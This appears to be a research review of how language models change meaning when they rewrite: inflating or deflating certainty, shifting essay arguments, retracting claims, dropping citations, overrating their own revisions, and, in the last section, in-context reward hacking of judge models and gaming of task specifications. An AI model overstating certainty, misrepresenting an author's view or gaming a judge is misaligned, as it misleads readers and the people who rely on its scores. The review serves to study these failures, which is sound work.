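Belem and colleagues call this kind of change certainty distortion: a change in how sure a text sounds during a rewrite that was meant to preserve its meaning. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change from an original *x*ₒ to a model's version *x*ₘ is

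δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the original.

Existing classifiers that score one text at a time were not sensitive enough to estimate δ. One of them scored a sentence 0.997 for certainty when it said the findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 when it said they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts side by side, without labels showing which was the original, and choose from five options ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran each pair in both orders and counted it as unchanged if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions.

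To validate the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. So the judge is at least as good as one person at a task that people find hard. In an early trial, it also gave false alarms, reporting a difference in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain.

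### How often models change certainty

Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers, either as a paraphrase or as a sentence for the *New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or in plain language for a patient. Half of the radiology sentences came from a pool chosen for its uncertainty. The table gives the share of rewrites with a change in certainty in either direction:

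| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally often on science. On radiology, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

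Most of these changes were slight. If only the "clearly" verdicts count, the rate for news falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The rate also depends on the measuring tool, and one of the older classifiers found changes in only 6% to 13% of the radiology paraphrases, nearly all of them toward more certainty. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

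Results for whole documents were mixed. In paraphrases and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one for every model. In full radiology reports, the rate was 2% to 5%. Nobody has validated the document-level judge against human readers.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a much bigger problem in clinical documents. In 1,200 documents, they marked 9,184 phrases that showed how sure the writer was about a finding, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the statements into definite assertions. The two studies' results probably differ partly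 because Du and colleagues looked only at the marked phrases, while Belem and colleagues' figure covers whole reports, in which most sentences are plain descriptions that express no uncertainty.

A summary can also overclaim by making a finding broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 model-written summaries for changes such as turning a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general. The odds of finding a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Asking for accuracy made broad generalisations more common. They appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts themselves, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request, and 80% after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee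 compared the summaries with the original texts and didn't assess whether the broader claims were warranted, so some of the unfaithful summaries may be true.

The same pattern may appear in published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges, but the field's habits may have changed for other reasons.

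### Repeated paraphrases, larger models and a direct instruction

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round. With radiology sentences, it kept growing in one direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain stayed about the same. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step is small enough that an editor comparing neighbouring versions might let it pass. (Earlier studies of such chains, which Belem and colleagues cite, found drift in facts and tone as well.)

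The radiology sentences may have kept changing for longer because they contained more hedges that rewriting could remove. They had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. Belem and colleagues treat this only as a possible contributor.

Larger models did somewhat better, depending on the family. This table splits the changes in news rewriting by direction, with the decreases calculated by subtraction:

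| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models inflated certainty less often. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the smallest model in its family, but lowered it twice as often as it raised it. In radiology paraphrases, however, GPT-5.4 mostly raised certainty.

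Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these lowered the average rate of distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty but left the imbalance between them. Only the third made them roughly equal.

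Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise from the judge. Still, a single rewrite may be wrong in either direction even though the average is balanced. Du and colleagues also found that an explicit instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain didn't fully prevent the problem.

### Which explanations survive

Chance in the choice of words doesn't explain the distortion. When Belem and colleagues made the models always pick the most probable next token, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through increases in certainty. (Peters and Chin-Yee saw the opposite with overgeneralisation, which was less common at the least random setting.)

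A hedged sentence may have more room to become certain than to become vaguer, but that alone can't explain the imbalance Belem and colleagues found on science. They checked this by comparing equally large groups of the most and least certain sentences. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

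Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty. Shorter rewrites tended to sound more certain, and a model that cuts words may cut the hedges first. But among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty about half the time. The models also did not seem to be strengthening claims they agreed with, since their opinion of a claim had almost no correlation with the change in certainty (about −0.1).

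It is harder to rule out that the models imitate journalists. News stories written by people about the same findings differed in certainty from the papers 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, and the models also distorted paraphrases, which don't call for a journalistic style. But the models may have learned a typical style for each kind of text and may apply it whatever the source says. Training on human preferences could also contribute, because earlier work found that preference data are biased against expressions of uncertainty. That work studied answers to questions, not rewrites, and Belem and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

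They also couldn't explain why the results were worse for scientific sentences than for radiology sentences. This might be partly because the prompt for paraphrasing scientific sentences told the model to avoid copying phrases, while the radiology prompt didn't. A model that can't reuse "may" has to replace it, and few other words express exactly the same degree of certainty.

### Changes of argument in edited essays

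An editor can also change what a text argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each essay, and its author had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the author's own.

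They converted every essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and plotted how far each revision had moved. The students' revisions moved a little in various directions, while the models' moved further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary and cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions, as they replaced personal stories with impersonal argument.

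Small revisions aren't necessarily better, since a student who changes little may have ignored good advice. The clearest evidence of harm is in individual passages. One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude, revising for grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready but dropped the "perhaps", and added a hope of reaping the cars' advantages later. The revision sounds more certain than the original, favours the cars more, and hardly makes sense as an argument.

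Abdulhai and colleagues stress that meaning shifted considerably even when they asked only for grammar or minimal edits, but their appendix reports smaller shifts for the grammar edits. Without the expert's comments, the models moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013, as measured with one embedding. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large (0.033 to 0.042). The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar.

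The "minimal" edits changed the essays a lot, but the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" and keep to a similar word count, not to make minimal edits. The results are therefore good evidence that a general request to revise changes what an essay argues, but much weaker evidence that a model can't correct grammar without changing the argument. The self-driving example does show that a model sometimes changes the argument even when asked only to correct grammar.

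### Neutral essays and heavy use

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, with no limits on how they used it. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of their text. A judge model classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users than among people without access.

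That is a relative increase, and it doesn't come from the randomised comparison. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money might be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues disclose that they divided the group by this choice, and they did so before analysing the results. That prevented them from picking a convenient dividing line, but it doesn't make the groups comparable. A randomised estimate would compare all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't. It would probably show a smaller difference, since the light users wrote much like the people without access.

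Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, but there are no earlier opinions to compare the essays with, because the questionnaire before the task asked about writing and AI and not about money and happiness. Heavy users did say their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. It seems too strong to call an essay dishonest if its author accepts its neutral conclusion. The word fits the grammar edit better, because there the student had already stated a view and the model replaced it under the student's name.

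### When models add doubts

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) found that recent GPT models often make a text less bold when they revise it. Twelve models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and were told to make each paragraph hold up under peer review. Another model then counted "ungrounded qualifications", which are sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the paragraph. It also checked whether the revision kept, softened or retracted each original claim.

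In a second experiment, four of the models first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised it to answer the review, which is a revision loop like *Self-Refine*. The last column gives the result after one such round:

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, results paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted | Claims retracted after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
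| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

One paper said that a network "has better stability properties", but a model's revision after self-review said that the authors "do not claim" this. The doubts came from the model's own review, not from new evidence. By the third round of revision, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

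The number of qualifications depended greatly on the wording of the request. When asked only to polish the text, no model used more qualifications than the authors had, even after three rounds. GPT-6-astra used about 80% as many when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked for one that would survive peer review, and it used the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. This helps to reconcile the study with Belem and colleagues' results, because models tend to strengthen a claim when told to restate it and soften it when told to look for weaknesses.

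Models are often justified in retracting a claim. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged GPT-6-astra's changes to 58 claims under the prompt about a reviewer's concerns. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both considered 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. In no case did both think the paper supported the retracted claim. So these retractions mostly made the text more honest, even though the model had seen only one paragraph of each paper.

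The students judged the added qualifications less favorably. Of the 60 they checked, most of them added by GPT-6-astra, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Redundant qualifications make the authors' position harder to see, though they aren't dishonest. Four other PhD students found GPT-6-astra's versions harder to read than versions that had only been polished, and rated the authors' certainty at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the polished versions. AI reviewers, by contrast, lowered their scores by an average of 0.8 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues had the qualifications removed. A revision loop that keeps whichever version an AI reviewer prefers would therefore tend to keep the qualifications.

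A needless retraction is more serious. It claims less than the evidence supports, so it doesn't overstate anything about the research subject, but it can mislead readers about the evidence. One paper had readability scores showing that one set of summaries simplified its sources more than another did. GPT-6-astra wrote instead that authorship and length alone "do not establish the degree of simplification". That may be true, but it wrongly suggests that the paper had no better evidence.

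### Clinicians who add hedges

People who edit a model's draft sometimes add doubts too. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians signed. The AI systems had drafted the notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had contained none and removed it from 3,135. The most common substitution was from "likely" to "possibly".

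This is weak evidence that clinicians were correcting overconfident drafts. The number of hedges in the reworded passages rose by 49%, but the passages also grew by 43%, so hedges were hardly more frequent per word than before. The list of 536 hedging terms also included words like "if" and "or", which often express no doubt. And Zhou and colleagues compared the drafts only with the final notes, so they couldn't check whether a draft had left out a doubt that the clinician voiced during the visit.

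Still, when a clinician changes "likely" to "possibly", the change may rest on information the drafting model lacked, such as an examination or a test result. In that case the draft overstated what the clinician knew, and the edit makes the note more honest. Clinicians in earlier interviews also said they hedge because phrases such as "low suspicion" offer some legal protection. A hedge added for that reason may understate what the clinician believes, and researchers can't distinguish it from real doubt by counting hedging words.

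## Does revision improve substance or mainly style?

Substance includes whether a text's claims are true, whether it covers what the task requires, and whether a translation keeps the original's meaning. Style is how the text reads. Most experiments that separate the two measure quality rather than harmlessness or honesty, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. They are still relevant because readers may trust a mistranslation more when it reads smoothly, even though it is no more accurate.

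### Telling the two apart

An overall verdict on an answer is a poor guide to its substance. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted a single error into each of a set of good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. In one example, the error removes the condition from a database command, so it deletes all users instead of only inactive ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the damaged answers with the originals, it preferred the originals at least 96% of the time.

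A weaker model then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a simulated user's complaint about the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. The reviser had missed these errors without the complaint, so they were probably harder to spot. The two revisions also differed in wording and layout, whereas the damaged answer and its original differed in little except the error.

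Researchers therefore use narrower measures. A grader can check an answer against a list of required content, regardless of how well it reads, but the list doesn't cover other content, and a longer answer has more chances to mention an item. Raters who don't know which text is the revision can score accuracy, fluency and style separately, but they may still judge a smooth sentence to be more accurate. A judge can compare the text's meaning with that of a reference, such as a professional translation, but may penalise a good answer that differs from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in a text, because they then know exactly what the reviser should restore.

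Studies of revision need to control for length separately, because revised answers can be much longer than the originals, as Aligner's revisions of Claude 2's answers were. Researchers can compare texts of equal length or count errors per thousand words.

### Rising self-scores and flat quality

In early experiments, revision improved style but not substance. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English, then revise the translations for ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation. Each minor error took off 1 point and each major error took off 5, down to a minimum score of −25. The researchers kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

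Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average gap between the score a model gives its own text, θ̂ᵢ, and the true score, θᵢ:

bias = (1/*n*) Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

The E marks an expected value, since a model may score the same text differently on different tries. A positive bias means that the model overrates its own work. The true score comes from BLEURT, a program that estimates a translation's quality by comparing it with a reference. BLEURT's results were converted to the same scale as the model's scores.

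A model that slightly overrates most texts and badly underrates a few can have a bias of zero. To catch such cases, they also measured how lopsided the gaps were. If *x*ᵢ is the gap for text *i*, the distance skewness is

1 − Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / Σ|*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ|

where both sums run over all pairs of texts. If overrating and underrating mirror each other, the two sums are equal and the skewness is 0. If the model overrates every text by the same amount, the upper sum is zero and the skewness is 1.

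Self-bias grew over ten rounds of revision. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores, while BLEURT scores did not improve. A graduate student who marked 50 Yoruba translations from before and after revision also found no measurable gain in quality. Measured against the student's marks, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

In one example, a Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's draft translation described four rats without diabetes that have developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the animals' age and medical history were still wrong. The human rater still scored the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

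Some of the growth in self-bias comes from how the loop selects versions. If it keeps only versions with higher scores, the scores can't fall, and even random variation will push them up. Xu and colleagues saw this effect without any revision when they had three open models write several translations and choose the best by their own scores. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. The flat quality is therefore a more important result than the growth in bias.

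Revision did improve style. Scores on UniEval, another automatic measure, rose steadily for fluency and understandability with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The models also seemed to rate text higher when it was in their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations, quality fell but the scores they gave became more inflated.

Outside feedback reduced self-bias. It came from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with the reference translation and marks the place, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 translated the mice, their age and their recovery correctly within two revisions, and BLEURT scores rose for all three models tested. The experiment shows that the models could translate better when their errors were pointed out, much as an answer key helped in mathematics, but a critic in ordinary use wouldn't have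 a reference translation. Larger model size also helped. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, though it didn't disappear, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. That comparison covers only one family of models and one language.

### Checklists for open-ended answers

These models are old, and translation from Yoruba is an unusual task. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems in 11 domains. About a third of the problems are in mathematics, and others are essay questions from the California bar exam and South Korean university entrance tests. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For an essay on hate crimes against Asian Americans, one question is whether the answer identified the central phenomenon in the first passage. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human experts 90% of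 the time.

Each model wrote a first answer and could then revise it over four more turns. In self-refinement, it received no feedback and decided for itself when to stop. In guided refinement, it learned which checklist items it had failed. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every item:

| Model | Fully correct, first answer | Fully correct, self-refined | Fully correct, guided | Items met, first answer | Items met, self-refined |
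|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% | 35.0% | 29.1% |

Self-refinement changed the share of fully correct answers by between −2.5 and +2.6 points across all the models. The 31.3% and 29.1% that the abstract gives as baseline scores for Gemini and GPT-5 are actually their scores after five turns.

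The share of items met and the share of fully correct answers can move in opposite directions, as they did for Gemini. Suppose two answers are each checked against ten items, and one meets nine and the other six. If revision adds the missing item to the first answer and removes three from the second, half the answers are now fully correct, but the share of items met has fallen from 75% to 65%. An answer that is already incomplete can lose many items without changing the share of fully correct answers. DeepSeek-R1's share of items met fell ten points, while its share of fully correct answers barely changed.

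GPT-5 gained five points in items met, one of the largest gains in the study, but some of that may come from completing unfinished answers on the second turn rather than from better judgement. On the first turn, it met fewer items than GPT-4.1 but had more fully correct answers, so its answers tended to be either complete or very poor. The 10,000-token limit on reasoning models may have cut some of the poor ones short.

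The guided feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading, so the results show that most of the stronger models can add the required content once they know what it is, but not that they can find it themselves. Lee and colleagues also gave models the whole checklist from the second turn onwards, without marking the failed items. Gemini's share of fully correct answers rose to 70.7% after one revision and reached 75.8% by the end. When models received only half of the items as feedback, they addressed those and mostly neglected the rest.

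Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine their answers but often fail to identify what needs fixing. The question may instead have left some requirements unclear. Huang and colleagues found this fault in the concept-listing task from *Self-Refine*, where a clearer drafting prompt improved the output more than revision did. No model in Lee and colleagues' study received the checklist before writing its first answer, so a single pass with the checklist might have done as well.

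Law was a partial exception. When revising without feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 percentage points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about eleven and seven more fully correct answers out of 142 problems. GPT-5, by contrast, improved in mathematics and statistics but not in law.

### Research reports and their citations

A checklist can show that revision failed to add substance, but it takes a separate score for style to show that the text became more polished. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, used both. They tested five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. After each first report, they asked the agent to reflect on it and revise. These are the average changes, in percentage points, over three collections of questions:

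| Agent | Required content covered | Cited claims that the source supports | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | −2.1 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | −5.9 | −61.3 | +4.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | +3.6 | −5.5 | −0.1 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | −0.3 | – | −0.3 |
| DR Tulu | −0.5 | −4.1 | −1.4 |

The results for the first two agents are consistent with the suspicion that revision improves a text's presentation but worsens its content. The results for the others are not, though their presentation scores were already so high that they had little room to rise. LangChain's agent covered more of the required content after revising.

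The fall in citation support matters for honesty as well as quality. Perplexity's agent omitted all citations from 68% of its revised reports. The claims may still have been true, but a reader could no longer check what they were based on.

When a simulated user pointed out one missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time, but they weakened or lost about 31% of the items they had covered before, and total coverage fell for four of the five agents. Chen and colleagues didn't penalise length, and Perplexity's first reports, which covered the most, were about twice as long as the others.

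### Literary translation

The most detailed evidence on style comes from *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of fiction translation in seven language pairs, six from English and one from Japanese to Chinese. The conference abstract lists six models, while the preprint has results for nine.

The experiments varied how much text a model translated at once, how much it revised at once, and what instructions it received. The recommended recipe is to translate a document of about 2,000 words in one go, then revise it sentence by sentence with the whole source and draft in view. This typically changed 25% to 40% of the words and helped all nine models. Most models changed very little when asked to revise the whole document at once. Several gained more from revising a paragraph at a time, so the recipe is a safe default but not always the best choice.

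A plain request for a better translation worked at least as well overall as more elaborate prompts. Telling the model to list its errors first often did about as well, but less consistently, and the errors it listed had little in common with those listed by a separate judge model. A four-step procedure of research, drafting, refinement and proofreading did worse. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 revised its translation without seeing the source. Fluency rose by 2.0 points, nearly as much as with the source (2.6), but accuracy fell by 3.8. Much of the improvement in fluency evidently didn't depend on the source text.

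Professional translators then rated the drafts and revisions of four models, over a million words in all, without knowing which system had produced which text. They marked each error by type and severity and also gave an overall impression out of 100. These are the changes after revision with the plain request:

| Model | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
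| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Tan and colleagues summarise the gains as mainly in fluency, but for three of the four models, the translators found larger gains in style and terminology. Length is unlikely to explain the results, because the automatic scores counted errors per 1,000 tokens and no translation differed in length from its source by more than 20%.

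Accuracy fell slightly after revision for three models and rose for GPT-OSS-120B, which had by far the least accurate drafts. One would expect this from the fix and break rates, because less accurate drafts have more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to break.

In a second human study, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's draft and revised translations in passages of 200 to 300 words. They preferred the revision for fluency in 76.5% of cases and the draft in 2.0%. But they also preferred the revision for accuracy, by 50.0% to 15.7%, with the rest tied. Nearly all of the accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties, while in German it won 14 of 27. Revision may have made the Spanish translations more accurate, or the smoother Spanish may have seemed more accurate to the translators.

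Tan and colleagues suggest that a reviser pulls the text towards what it would have written itself, rather than looking for errors. The best support comes from having models revise each other's drafts. On the automatic scale, DeepSeek-V3 raised the drafts of the much weaker Qwen2.5-14B from 64.8 to 88.3 in three rounds, close to the 89.8 it reached with its own drafts. When Qwen revised DeepSeek's drafts, the score fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round. The draft still mattered, because Qwen's revisions of DeepSeek's drafts stayed well above any of its revisions of its own.

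Two other tests are less convincing. The words that the models revised were no more likely than others to be ones they had been unsure of when drafting. But a model can be confident and wrong, so a good editor wouldn't necessarily concentrate on those words either. Tan and colleagues also computed the average log-probability that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to each token of a translation *y*, with and without the source *x*:

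*s*(*y* | *x*) = (1/|*y*|) log *p*(*y* | *x*)  and  *s*(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) log *p*(*y*)

After four rounds, *s*(*y*) had risen by 0.057 and *s*(*y* | *x*) had fallen by 0.175. The paper interprets this as a move towards natural prose and away from the source. But the fall in *s*(*y* | *x*) is hard to interpret, because the model wrote its draft by always picking the most probable next token given the source, so most changes would make the text less probable.

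### Where substance improves

Revision can improve substance as well as style. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback. It repaired about 90% when told only that something was wrong, 93% when given a description of the problem and 95.6% when given an explanation of the solution. Qwen3-8B repaired fewer than half of the errors without feedback and about 80% when given the solution. Feedback also shifted the edits from tone and formatting towards facts, completeness and logic.

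These rates are probably higher than a model would achieve when fixing its own mistakes, because OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers and Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors that it later repaired. When the complaints came from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89%, but the judge's verdicts on those cases agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

Substance also improved in other tasks. Models corrected logical formulas whose solutions they could test, made biographies more accurate by checking one claim at a time, and removed harmful content when instructed to look for it. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on writing texts with about 30 given concepts, the share of texts that included every concept rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round. In most of these cases, the reviser had a specific requirement to check the text against.

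A general request for improvement supplies no such requirement, and a model can improve fluency from the text alone. In one experiment with repeatedly edited essays, human raters saw continuing improvement only in grammar. The critic's habits may also matter. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) found that models giving feedback on stories commented more than people did on style and on adding or removing information, while people commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, and more often said that a story had no problems.

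## When do revision loops raise the judge's score without raising quality?

If a judge rewards polish, a loop that follows the judge's comments will add polish, and the score will rise whether or not the text improves in any other way. This is called in-context reward hacking, after reward hacking in training, where optimizing for the score changes a model's weights instead of its text.

### Optimising a text without training the model

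Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning can rarely measure what they want, so they reward a substitute, such as the score of a model that predicts human ratings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problems this causes to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Early in training, high scores correlate with good answers. Later, the model's answers become less like the ones the scoring model learned from, and surface features such as length or an authoritative tone start to dominate the score.

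A revision loop doesn't change the model's weights, but the judge's scores and comments go into the prompt for the next version, so they steer the text much as training would. Suppose a judge gives confident wording higher scores and can't check facts. If its comments call for firmer claims and the reviser complies, the score rises even if the claims are wrong, and the next round starts from the firmer text. This can happen without either model trying to cheat. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and other models trained to be honest can start gaming a task's specification just by reflecting on repeated attempts.

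Revision loops can raise the judge's score without raising quality when the judge's errors differ between answers, because a loop can then move towards the overrated ones. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the possible inflation is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of good answers, *u* the share of bad ones that the judge accepts, and *v* the share of good ones that it rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the true share of good answers by

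(1 − *a*)*u* − *av*

which can never be more than 1 − *a*. When most answers are already good, the judge has few bad ones to overrate.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) derived this limit and tested it by training Qwen3 models on their own verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. It judged its own answers, and training made it more likely to give the ones it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the models could reason and got most problems right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

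Zhou also found the effect without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked one that it judged correct. The gap between its approval and the programs' real success rate grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A revision loop that keeps the highest-scoring version makes this kind of choice every round.

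### The essay-editing experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on revision loops, in which people scored the texts by the same criteria as the judge. Xu and colleagues had already seen scores inflate in translation, but they measured quality mostly with a program.

The experiment started with 23 personal essays written for university applications. One model played both author and judge, under different instructions. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the student's original. The procedure ran once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

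The author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three rounds of their exchange. This gave four settings and 92 chains of essays for each model.

For comparison, 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Each essay had three raters, and no rater saw two versions from the same chain. A second copy of the model, the "offline" judge, also scored the essays one at a time without seeing any history, and its scores didn't affect the revisions.

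With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters at first scored the students' essays about equally. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores.

With GPT-4, the judge in the loop also gave higher scores than the human raters, but the raters' scores rose towards the end. So GPT-4's revisions seem to have helped somewhat, though less than the judge's scores suggested.

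For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which both the human and judge scores kept improving. On every other item, the human scores levelled off after one revision or dropped in the last few rounds.

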